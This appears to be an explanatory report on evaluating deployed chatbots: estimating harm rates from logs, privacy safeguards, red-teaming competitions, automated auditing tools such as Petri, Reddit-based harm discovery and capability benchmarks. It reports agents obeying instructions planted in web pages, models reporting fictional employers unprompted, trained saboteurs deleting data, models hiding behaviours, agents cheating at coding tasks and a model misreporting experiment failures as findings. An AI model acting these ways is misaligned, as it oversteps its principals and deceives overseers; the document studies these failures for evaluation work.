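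The overall rate of problems in Sharma and colleagues' study may not apply to another chatbot, because it depends partly on what people use the chatbot for. About 40% of the conversations in the study were about software, where problems were rare. A chatbot that people used less for software would have a higher overall rate even if it behaved the same way on every subject, just as the dose-drafting system's overall accuracy fell when more of the patients were children.

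### How many users are in distress?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of conversation that worried the company.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 0.15%, counting explicit signs of planning or intent | 0.05%, counting explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent |
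| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like, asked mental health experts to review them, and then used them to estimate how common each kind was in real traffic. The attachment guide, for example, separates healthy use from signs that someone is neglecting relationships, obligations or their own well-being in favor of ChatGPT. OpenAI calls the numbers an initial analysis and warns that they may change materially as its methods improve. Some people appear in more than one row.

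ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at the time, and 0.15% of 800 million is 1.2 million people. The share of users is higher than the share of messages because one person may send a hundred ordinary messages and a few worrying ones. In July 2025, people sent about 26 messages a week on average. At that rate, 0.03% of messages spread over 0.15% of users comes to about five messages each. Random grading errors would be spread across more users, so this is some reason to think that the grader is detecting a real pattern. That pattern might still not be the intended one, since a novelist writing dialogue for a lonely character could be wrongly flagged five times.

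These figures measure something much narrower than emotional conversation in general. Chatterji and colleagues classified 1.9% of messages as about relationships and personal reflection, more than 60 times the share that OpenAI linked to heightened attachment. A message asking how to apologise to a sister, for example, is about relationships but doesn't indicate heightened attachment.

### When most of the flags are wrong

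OpenAI compares its problem to testing for a rare disease. If only one person in 10,000 is ill, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The same arithmetic applies to any rare behaviour. Let p be the true share of conversations that contain it, s the share of those that the grader catches, and f the share of all other conversations that it flags by mistake. The reported rate is

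r = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose the true rate is 0.1%, and the grader catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Then

r = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999 ≈ 1.09%

Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful, and a grader catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 900 harmful conversations and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its flags would be right, and the reported rate would be about 11 times the true one.

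False alarms can also hide progress. If the developer made the behaviour 80% less common, the reported rate would fall only from 1.09% to 1.02%.

Evaluators who know s and f can recover the true rate by rearranging the formula:

p = (r − f)/(s − f)

Here that gives (0.01089 − 0.01)/(0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001, or 0.1%, which is the true rate. But the correction works only if they know f very precisely. If f is really 1.1% and they use 1%, they will get about 0.21%, twice the true rate. If f is really 0.9%, they will get a negative number. To measure f to within 0.1 percentage points, they would need to check about 38,000 harmless conversations by hand.

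It takes much less work to check the flags. If v is the share of flags that are right, then

p = r × v/s

Someone who read 1,000 flagged conversations would find about 83 real cases, which would put the true rate between roughly 0.08% and 0.12%. This estimate still requires a person to read 1,000 private conversations. It also depends on knowing s, the share of real cases that the grader flags, which is hard to measure because the 100 cases it missed are somewhere among 989,000 unflagged conversations.

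Another grader can check the flags instead. If it keeps 95% of the real cases and only 1% of the false alarms, about 90% of the remaining flags will be right. But this works only if the two graders make different mistakes, and two models from the same company may well make some of the same ones.

OpenAI does not give its graders' error rates, so readers can't make these corrections. If the 0.03% for emotional attachment is the uncorrected share of messages flagged, a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 messages would account for a third of it. The estimates give a rough indication of scale, but they are too unreliable to show that attachment is three times as common as signs of psychosis.

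Tamkin and colleagues found false alarms by comparing Anthropic's safety filters with a model's ratings of how worrying each conversation was. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 across groups of conversations. But the filters often flagged people who wanted help with a CV, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage their weapons did. The filters also missed many translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic's rules prohibit. The comparison treats the model's ratings as correct, so it can't reveal mistakes that the model and the filters share.

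### What zero cases can rule out

Suppose evaluators search a random sample of a million conversations for a dangerous behaviour and find none. If it occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance of finding none in N is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

This falls to 5% when pN is about 3, so we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/N, or about three in a million.

Finding no cases of a behavior in a sample of a million conversations does not exclude a rate of one in ten million. At that rate, a sample of this size would contain no cases about 90% of the time, yet a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten cases every day. To rule out a rate that high, evaluators would need to search about 30 million conversations and find no cases.

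They would also need a grader that never misses a case. If the grader catches a share s of cases, the limit rises to 3/(sN). For example, if it catches half, a million conversations with no detected cases give a limit of six in a million. The limit also applies only to the kinds of users in the sample, so millions of consumer conversations provide no evidence about a danger that arises only when a company connects the model to its own database.

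Clio is a poor tool for finding behaviour this rare, even when the sample is large enough to contain some. If five people out of a million asked for the same dangerous thing, Clio would either remove their requests because the group was below the minimum size or put them in a larger group on a related subject. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it can't be relied on to find an isolated case of extreme misuse.

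### Privacy and detail

Clio protects people partly by removing small groups. Tamkin and colleagues tested its protections on 5,000 conversations, using a model to detect private information, defined as anything that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation. The model found private information in about 10% of the original conversations, about 1.5% of the first summaries and none of the final group descriptions. It had been 98% accurate on a test set, but the team had made the private examples in that set by inserting invented details into harmless descriptions, and real leaks may be harder to spot.

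Before publishing the results of the 2026 pilot, Anthropic gave them to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks to try to identify someone. They linked one group to a popular open-source program but could not identify any users. In *CLIOPATRA*, however, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) used artificial medical conversations and their own copy of Clio to show that an attacker could sometimes recover private details from its summaries. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the Imperial audit did not test for this attack, and that only formal guarantees would be enough.

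Formal guarantees are easier to give for numbers than for descriptions. OpenAI uses one called differential privacy for Signals, its public statistics on ChatGPT use, which draw on 100,000 messages a month from July 2024 to December 2025. It adds random noise to each count so that the published figures would look much the same with or without any one message. For any possible result,

P(result with the message) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

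OpenAI set ε to 2, and δ is tiny. Since e² is about 7.4, someone who thought there was a 1% chance that a particular message was in the data could become at most about 7% sure after seeing the statistics. The guarantee covers single messages, so it is weaker for a person who sent hundreds.

All these protections reduce the detail researchers can see. Noise that changes a count by 50 hardly affects a topic with 20,000 messages, but it makes a count of 40 useless. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially after the Imperial College audit. Larger minimums will make it harder to identify people, but also to see unusual uses. Anthropic also draws a new random sample for each study and doesn't follow people over time, so Sharma and colleagues could examine only one conversation at a time. They could see someone say that they cannot get through the day without Claude, but not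 whether that person had depended on it less six months earlier.

### What the records leave out

Both companies' studies exclude most business use. For example, a hospital chatbot that runs on Claude through the API would not appear in any of the Anthropic results described here. The hospital would have to study its own records, and outsiders usually have even less access to those records than to the developer's. Chatterji and colleagues also left out deleted conversations, and people may be especially likely to delete the ones they regret.

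Even complete records would show only what people typed and what the system replied. If two people get the same wrong answer about ibuprofen and close the window, their records will look identical, even if one asks a pharmacist and the other takes the tablets. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that someone had acted on a distorted belief or regretted following Claude's advice. Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and later came back to say the words had not felt like their own. The researchers found signs that a distorted belief had taken hold in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of actions against the person's own values in 0.018%. They think the true figures are probably higher, because many people would not return to tell a chatbot that its advice had turned out badly.

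## How do evaluators find problems that nobody specified in advance?

Open-ended evaluation is the search for problems that nobody specified in advance. Evaluators usually repeat a cycle of gathering varied behaviour, looking for patterns, naming a candidate problem, then writing a criterion for that problem and measuring it. For example, before OpenAI could write a guide to the signs of emotional attachment to ChatGPT and use it to count them, someone had to notice that attachment might be a problem.

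Suppose a nurse reads 200 conversations from a hospital's chatbot and notices that the chatbot told three patients it had passed their message to a doctor, although it has no tool to do so. She calls this "false handover". The hospital writes a criterion ("the chatbot says it has contacted staff, and the logs show no contact") and grades 2,000 new conversations against it. The graders may find that some cases are false claims and others are promises the chatbot can't keep. The hospital would then split the criterion in two and measure again.

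Evaluators can look for patterns by clustering private conversations, as Clio does, or by searching databases of reported harm. They can also invite people to attack a system, use another model to question it, or read what its users write in public.

### Inviting people to break a system

Red-teaming is an attempt to make a system fail. A developer may hire a few specialists, hold a public competition, or run a reward scheme (often called a bug bounty) that pays people for each confirmed flaw they report. Specialists may know a field such as medicine well, while a competition attracts more people with different ideas. A reward scheme can stay open for years and catch flaws that later updates introduce.

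*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition that Gray Swan AI held from 8 March to 6 April 2025, sponsored by UK AISI and several leading developers. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 by trying to make AI agents break their own rules. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, such as an assistant that must not show one patient's medical records to another, and simulated the agents' tools so that nobody would get hurt. The agents ran on 22 models, and competitors did not know which one they were facing. Competitors could win prizes for the most successes, for speed and for being the first to break a model. An automated judge ruled on each attempt, and human experts could settle appeals.

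Competitors made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. The organisers report a main success rate of 12.7% because they divide by user sessions instead of attempts. By that measure, competitors succeeded 5.7% of the time when they wrote to the agent directly and 27.1% when they planted instructions in material the agent would read, such as a web page.

The competition is strong evidence that these failures were possible, since competitors repeatedly got every model to show every kind of targeted behaviour. It provides little evidence about how often agents break their rules in ordinary use, where few people are trying to make them. There were fewer separate weaknesses than successes, because prizes for quantity encourage people to reuse whatever works. The organisers found groups of nearly identical messages that succeeded in at least five different scenarios.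 The ranking of models is also uncertain because OpenAI's o3 joined late, which may have raised its failure rate.

A low success rate per attempt may be too high if attackers can try repeatedly. At 3.4% per attempt, 20 independent attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. In practice, the odds may differ because a skilled attacker learns from each failure and a poor idea may never work.

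The organisers later selected 4,700 strong attacks and tried them on 19 models, two of which had not been in the competition. Most of the models broke nearly all the targeted rules within 10 to 100 tries. Because the organisers chose attacks that had worked before, the result shows that models share weaknesses, but not how well a typical attack would work.

This competition was only partly open-ended, because its organisers listed the failures in advance and left competitors to find ways of causing them. To learn about unexpected kinds of failure, an organiser has to accept reports that fit no category and pay someone to decide whether each one describes a real flaw. The number of reports is then hard to interpret, because a fall from 40 a month to 10 could mean that the system is safer or that the people looking for flaws have moved to a scheme that pays more.

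### Using one model to audit another

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that automates much of this probing. It works as follows:

1. A researcher writes seed instructions, which describe in plain language a situation to explore. One might put the model in charge of a fictional company's email.
2. An auditor, which is another language model, plans the test, writes the target model's standing instructions and invents tools for it.
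3. The auditor talks to the target, playing the users and making up the tools' results. It can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.
4. A judge model scores the transcript for qualities such as deception and sycophancy.
5. The researcher reads the most worrying transcripts and revises the instructions.

Anthropic first tried 111 seed instructions on 14 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly ahead of GPT-5. Anthropic made both the test and Sonnet 4.5, and it acknowledges that the model's tendency to speculate about being tested complicates the comparison.

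In the trial, several models also tried, without being asked, to report apparent wrongdoing by the fictional organisation they worked for, as Anthropic had previously seen Claude 4 do. To find out why, researchers gave models routine jobs, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and buried evidence of wrongdoing in the files. They then changed one feature at a time. Models tried to report much less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act, and somewhat less often when the organisation's leaders were not involved. Some even tried to report companies for putting sugar in sweets or pouring clean water into the sea. Anthropic suspects that the models were partly following a familiar kind of story.

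In those cases the tested models raised the false alarm, and Petri correctly flagged their behaviour. Petri can also raise false alarms itself when the judge gives harmless behaviour a bad score. In its announcement, Anthropic does not say how often this happens, so researchers need to read a transcript before treating its score as a finding.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), released in January, expanded the set to 181 seed instructions and made two changes meant to make the tests harder to recognise. Another model now checks each of the auditor's messages and sends back any that look implausible for rewriting, and researchers added concrete detail to the older instructions. Together, these changes reduced Claude models' explicit remarks about being tested by a median of 47%. But they also made opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some models missed them. A model can therefore score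 better on the more realistic test without being better behaved.

Petri's third version followed in May 2026, when Anthropic handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, to keep it independent of any developer. Another way to make tests more realistic is an add-on called Dish, which, according to Meridian Labs, tests a model inside the actual product's software, with its real instructions and tools. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) reports how much such materials help. In tests of whether coding agents cheat at their tasks, Petri's transcripts passed for real use only 4.6% of the time. The figure rose to 32.8% when the auditor had real instructions, tool descriptions and code. The rate of cheating did not change significantly.

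Petri's scores don't estimate how common a behavior is, because they depend on the mix of seed instructions, which Anthropic calls largely arbitrary. Doubling the number of situations that tempt a model to lie could double how often it lies in the tests.

Once an auditor has found a behaviour, researchers can study it with *Bloom*, a companion tool introduced by Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025). Bloom takes a description of the behaviour, generates many situations that might bring it out, and reports the share of conversations in which a judge model scores the behaviour at 7 or more out of 10. On 40 transcripts that the researchers also scored by hand, the best judge model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs. The reported share is useful for comparing models, but it comes from situations generated to bring out the behaviour. A developer who wants to know how many users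 are affected has to apply the criterion to production traffic.

### Listening to users

People often post on public forums about their experiences with AI, including effects that no conversation record would show. Two 2026 studies searched Reddit, a site divided into thousands of topic forums called subreddits.

Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, studied what harms people describe when nobody gives them a list. They labelled a small set of posts by hand and used it to write filtering instructions for a language model. They ran this filter on a sample from all active subreddits in May and June 2026 and chose the 1,000 subreddits with the highest share of posts about AI harms. They then collected 5.7 million posts from those subreddits, dating back to January 2025, and the filter kept 575,000.

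The model then summarised each post and extracted short concepts from the summaries, such as "API token leaks". It merged 1.6 million of these concepts into 43,000, arranged the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories, and assigned the posts to the categories. The researchers did not give it an existing list of AI risks to start from.

They checked the filter on 50 posts that it had kept and 50 that it had rejected. Of the kept posts, 35 described an AI harm, which suggests that about 400,000 of all 575,000 kept posts do. The reported recall, the share of real cases that the filter caught, is 97%. But that figure is for the checked posts, half of which the filter had kept, whereas it kept only about a tenth of the full collection. One of the 50 rejected posts also described an AI harm. If 2% of all 5.1 million rejected posts do, the filter missed about 100,000 and its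 recall was closer to 80%. Because this estimate relies on a single missed post, the true recall could be anywhere from about 40% to 99%.

The categories held up reasonably well. Two researchers checked 129 labels on 60 posts and judged 89% of the labels correct, though they initially disagreed about more than a quarter of the posts. Rowe and colleagues compared their categories with the 24 in the MIT AI Risk Repository, an expert list. Theirs fully covered 13, partly covered 8 and missed 3, including the concentration of power. They also found harms that the experts had not listed separately, such as grief when a company withdraws an AI companion. About 8,500 posts described this grief, with peaks in August 2025 and February 2026, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

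The researchers dropped the 23,000 rarest concepts to make the list manageable, but a new problem is likely to be rare at first, so this step may have removed some. They also chose subreddits by what people were discussing in mid-2026, so they may have left out forums where an earlier problem had died down. This could make some harms seem to grow faster than they did.

In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) studied 137,154 posts from one subreddit, written between December 2022 and November 2025. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a program that learns a set of features and describes each text by the few that fit it best. Theirs learned 128 features and described each post with four. A language model named each feature from example posts, then labelled which posts the feature applied to. Two other ways of grouping the posts produced largely similar features.

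The researchers then plotted how common each feature was and checked whether the trend changed direction at any of 12 major OpenAI releases. They counted a change only if it appeared in at least half of 100 random resamples of the posts. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support rose from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both trends turned upward around the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers do not claim to have proved that GPT-4o was the cause, and OpenAI made other changes at about the same time.

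They also designed a monitor that could have noticed the rise as it happened. It learns features from past posts and relearns them when they no longer describe new posts well. For each feature that someone chooses to watch, it tests whether

average in new posts > 1.05 × average in past posts

Because the monitor checks new posts every day, it uses a test that keeps the total chance of a false alarm below a set limit, here 10%, no matter how long it runs.

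When the monitor was run on the old posts in order, it raised an alert about therapy on 29 October 2024, nearly six months before the sycophantic GPT-4o update made the subject widely known. *The Washington Post* had published a story about chatbot therapy four days before the alert, and OpenAI had discussed emotional reliance in a safety document that August, but the alert would have added evidence that this use was growing.

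It was also the best of several results. The researchers chose to watch therapy because they already knew it mattered. The features learned in March 2023 never triggered an alert, and a broader feature for medical and psychological advice triggered one later. A feature for gratitude towards ChatGPT would have raised an alert about the same time, and someone in 2024 might not have known which of the two to take seriously. The monitor now runs daily on new posts, which will be a fairer test.

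### Who is missing, and why a discovery is not a rate

Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. Both studies also left out deleted posts and very short ones, and Dai and colleagues dropped posts with fewer than two comments. People can't report harm they haven't noticed, for example if they still believe a chatbot's wrong advice.

The same difficulty affects reports of delusions. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 accounts, some from users and some from other people. Loss of insight, where a person no longer recognises a belief as doubtful, was more common in the second-hand accounts. People who have lost insight are unlikely to say so, but other people may also be more inclined to report severe cases.

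Where evaluators look for problems can determine which ones they find. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) examined 2,428 posts from r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction and found that difficulty controlling one's own use was the most common kind of concern. This is to be expected, because one of the subreddits exists to discuss addiction. The posts can show what dependence feels like and how people try to stop, but not how many chatbot users are dependent.

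Even on a general forum, people post about what seems worth posting. Suppose 1% of users have some bad experience and are 20 times as likely as other users to write about ChatGPT. Their share of the posts will be

(0.01 × 20)/(0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 17%

Dai and colleagues found that emotional use figured in at least 30.5% of complaints about GPT-5 in the week after its release, although it accounts for only about 2% of ChatGPT messages, according to OpenAI's own study. The share of complaints doesn't measure how many people use ChatGPT for comfort, but it suggests that the change mattered a great deal to some of those who do. Developers could not learn this from the message count.

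### When a search finds nothing

Finding no problems means little unless the search would probably have found one that existed. Evaluators can check this by planting problems deliberately. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to openly sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data. They mixed these with two harmless models and asked a researcher to tell them apart using Petri's results from about 700 seed instructions. He identified all five correctly within two hours.

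Petri's summary report and average scores identified only one of the three sabotaging models. The judge had flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but averaging the scores hid it. The researcher found the other two by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. Including two harmless models in the test showed how suspicious such models can look. They also raised some red flags, including a misleading report by one of them, and he could not rule out sabotage by either.

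Catching three out of three saboteurs is encouraging, but it gives only an imprecise estimate of the catch rate. A method that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three about 5% of the time. The catch rate determines how reassuring it is to find nothing. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious fault. Finding nothing lowers that chance to about 5% if their search catches 80% of such faults, but only to about 14% if it catches 37%.

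Larger sets of planted faults give better estimates. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 models that have hidden behaviours and do not admit to them when asked, so that researchers can compare auditing methods. But researchers can only plant faults they have thought of, and an unforeseen fault may be harder to find. Results also depend on the auditor. When Gupta and colleagues tried different models as the auditor, GPT-5 barely brought out one planted habit that the others exposed clearly. Evaluators who report that a search found no faults should therefore say which auditor they used, what situations it explored and how many planted faults it caught.

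### Why confirmation needs new data

Anyone who searches through enough data will find striking patterns that arose by chance. Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time in every situation, and an auditor tries 700 situations three times each. In about five of them, the model will misbehave in at least two of the three runs. Those five are no more dangerous than the rest, and fresh runs would show the usual 5% rate, but someone who reads the transcripts may conclude that they are especially dangerous.

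Statistical corrections can help when researchers know how many patterns they examined. Dai and colleagues tested 86 features for long-term change. At the usual 5% significance level, about four would have appeared to change by chance even if none had, so they divided the level by 86. These corrections can't be used when someone reads transcripts until something looks odd, because nobody can count the patterns the reader would have found interesting.

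Evaluators can instead settle the criterion first and then apply it to data they did not use in the discovery. The new data should come from different users or a later period, since two messages from the same person may reflect the same quirk. Data from another kind of source are better still, because they are unlikely to share the first source's biases. Dai and colleagues, for example, point to Chowdhury and Garimella, who also found a rise in emotional use, in conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

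## How are a model's capabilities measured again after release?

A capability score can go out of date even if nobody retrains the model. When people give the model new tools, write better instructions for it or let it work longer on each answer, it starts to solve problems it failed when evaluators first tested it. A score therefore describes a model in a particular configuration, and even the best score so far may understate what the model can do.

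A model's score can jump after release if someone writes a better harness, the software that gives the model its task and carries out its actions. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, recorded 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the benchmark's standard harness and 99.9% with another. Both scores date from around the model's launch, so this gain was not one that users discovered months later. According to MindStudio, a company that sells AI software, the second harness appears to have kept the model's reasoning from one step to the next. MindStudio thinks the higher score may be a fair guide to products that do the same, but objects to comparing it with older models' scores from less favourable set-ups.

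Other harness changes have mattered much less. When METR moved its tests to new software, it ran five models on the same tasks under both systems. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under the old one, and the other three showed no clear difference, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

More computing time helps most when someone can check the answers. A model that solves a programming problem on 30% of independent attempts has a pass@8 (the chance that at least one of eight succeeds) of about 94%. As computing gets cheaper, more people can afford eight attempts, even though the model has not changed.

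Further training can also add abilities, and anyone can retrain a model whose developer has published its weights (the numbers that training sets). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for research on testing what such models could do if someone retrained them to cause harm. It recommends that developers run these tests before release, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

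### The time horizon

METR's 50% time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of task at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. Task length is how long human experts take to complete the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can grade them. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. It then chooses a harness for the model, adjusts it on a small separate set of tasks, and runs the model six times on each task in the main set. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated and check whether it had a large enough computing allowance.

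METR then fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

P(success) = σ(a(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human expert, h is the model's 50% horizon, and a sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Educational testing uses the same formula for ability, with log₂ h here as the ability and log₂ t as the difficulty. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

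Suppose that h is two hours and a is 0.6. The curve then predicts success on 77% of 30-minute tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. To find the 80% horizon, set the probability to 0.8 and solve for t:

t = h × 2^(−ln 4/a) ≈ 24 minutes

So a model with a two-hour horizon at 50% reliability has a horizon of less than half an hour at 80%.

The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not the time that a model can work alone, as people often assume. Models usually work several times faster than people on tasks they can complete. A model with a two-hour horizon can also have a chance of success far from 50% on a particular two-hour task. On tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The experts were new to each task, so two hours is closer to the time a new employee would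 need than to the time needed by someone who knows the project.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR expanded its test set from 170 to 228 tasks and measured some of the older models again.

| Model | First set of tasks | Enlarged set | 95% interval, enlarged set |
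|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% when METR measured it again with new tasks. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and random variation between runs, so the increase doesn't show that the model improved after release. The new tasks also made progress appear faster, cutting the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

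The enlarged set also soon became too easy to measure the best models reliably. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Weeks earlier, her median forecast for the best model at the end of 2026 had been 24 hours. In May, METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

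On 20 November 2026, METR published a new round of measurements with more open-ended and much longer tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. That is roughly a tenfold increase each year, compared with about threefold at the original rate.

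The models did worse when the work required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Objections to the time horizon

In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for this and other uncertainties in the human times. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed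 by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all the models alike shifts the trend line without changing its slope. But the doubling time could still be wrong if METR used stronger experts for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

METR's curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped this assumption and fitted a flexible curve to results from 26 models on 228 tasks. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose steadily outside that range. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Some of the rapid growth in horizons while models were crossing that flat stretch may reflect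 the tasks more than improvement in the models.

The most important objection for anyone who wants to use a model is that the tasks are unusually tidy. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends but very different horizons in other fields, including self-driving and computer use. Automatic grading can also make results look too good, since a program can pass its tests and still be unusable. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), a model worked on 18 real software issues, and its performance was substantially lower when people judged the whole result than when tests alone did. METR suspects that this partly explains why models with long horizons have not always made programmers faster.

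*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on AI work inside the two companies. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. These ratios are uncertain because Naam converted the benchmark horizons from another capability index rather than using METR's own measurements, and because some of the real requests may have been impossible. If a fifth of them were, even a perfect model could not exceed 80% success at any task length, and its 80% horizon would look tiny. Still, only very large errors could account for a factor of 33, so a company should not expect a model with a one-week benchmark horizon to take over a week of its employees' work.

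### Rankings from users' votes

Rankings from votes need no human times and no answer key. On LMArena, which began as Chatbot Arena, a user types a request and two anonymous models reply. The user then picks the more helpful reply, as *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) explains. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model one number R and assumes that

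P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The site chooses the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. If model A leads model B by 100 points, the formula gives A a probability of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%, of winning a comparison, so users would still prefer B's reply more than a third of the time. With a 20-point lead, A would win only 53% of the time.

Because votes keep arriving, the site measures a released model again for as long as people can choose it there. The requests are also new, which makes it harder for developers to train on the exact questions. But the ratings are relative, so a model's rank will fall when better rivals appear, even if its replies are as good as ever.

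A single rating also can't show that a model is strong in some areas and weak in others. Suppose users prefer A to B in 80% of votes on programming and 40% of votes on everything else. If a quarter of the votes concern programming, each model wins half of all votes and their ratings are equal. If programming rises to half of the votes, A wins 60% and leads by about 70 points, though neither model has changed. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* warns that developers can also fit a model to the formats and subjects that are popular on the site.

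Votes record people's first impressions, and people can like a wrong answer. OpenAI's small A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update had the same weakness.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that Chatbot Arena's rules distorted its ranking. It found that the site let a few favoured companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period it covers. Because the published score is the best of several, it violates the assumption of unbiased sampling in the ranking's Bradley-Terry model. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered several models on the real site and found that a company could gain an advantage even if its versions were identical or nearly so.

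LMArena replied that it invited all companies to submit more models, and that a company was not being treated unfairly just because another chose to submit more. It also said it made no sense to publish scores for models the public could not use.

The effect of picking the best-rated of several versions depends on why their ratings differ. If ten identical versions each get 3,000 votes against an equally good rival, the standard error of each rating is about 6 points, and the best of the ten ratings will be about 10 points too high on average. A gain of 100 points by luck alone would require fewer than 30 votes per version, so a gain that large from well-tested versions would mean that some really were more popular than others. Rating the released version only on new votes would remove the part of the gain due to luck, but not the advantage of having ten chances to find out what voters like.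 The site could publish the number of versions each company tried, without revealing any private scores, so that readers could allow for that advantage.

### Experts grading real work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tests models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first full round, from October. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that six models tried 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Graders checked the work against requirements that Epoch would expect an employee to meet, and each model's score is the share it met. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%.

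A model that scores 65% may have met only the easier requirements, so the score doesn't show how much of the job it did. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and allowed them so little output that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An automatic check that the experiment had run and produced a report could have missed this mistake.

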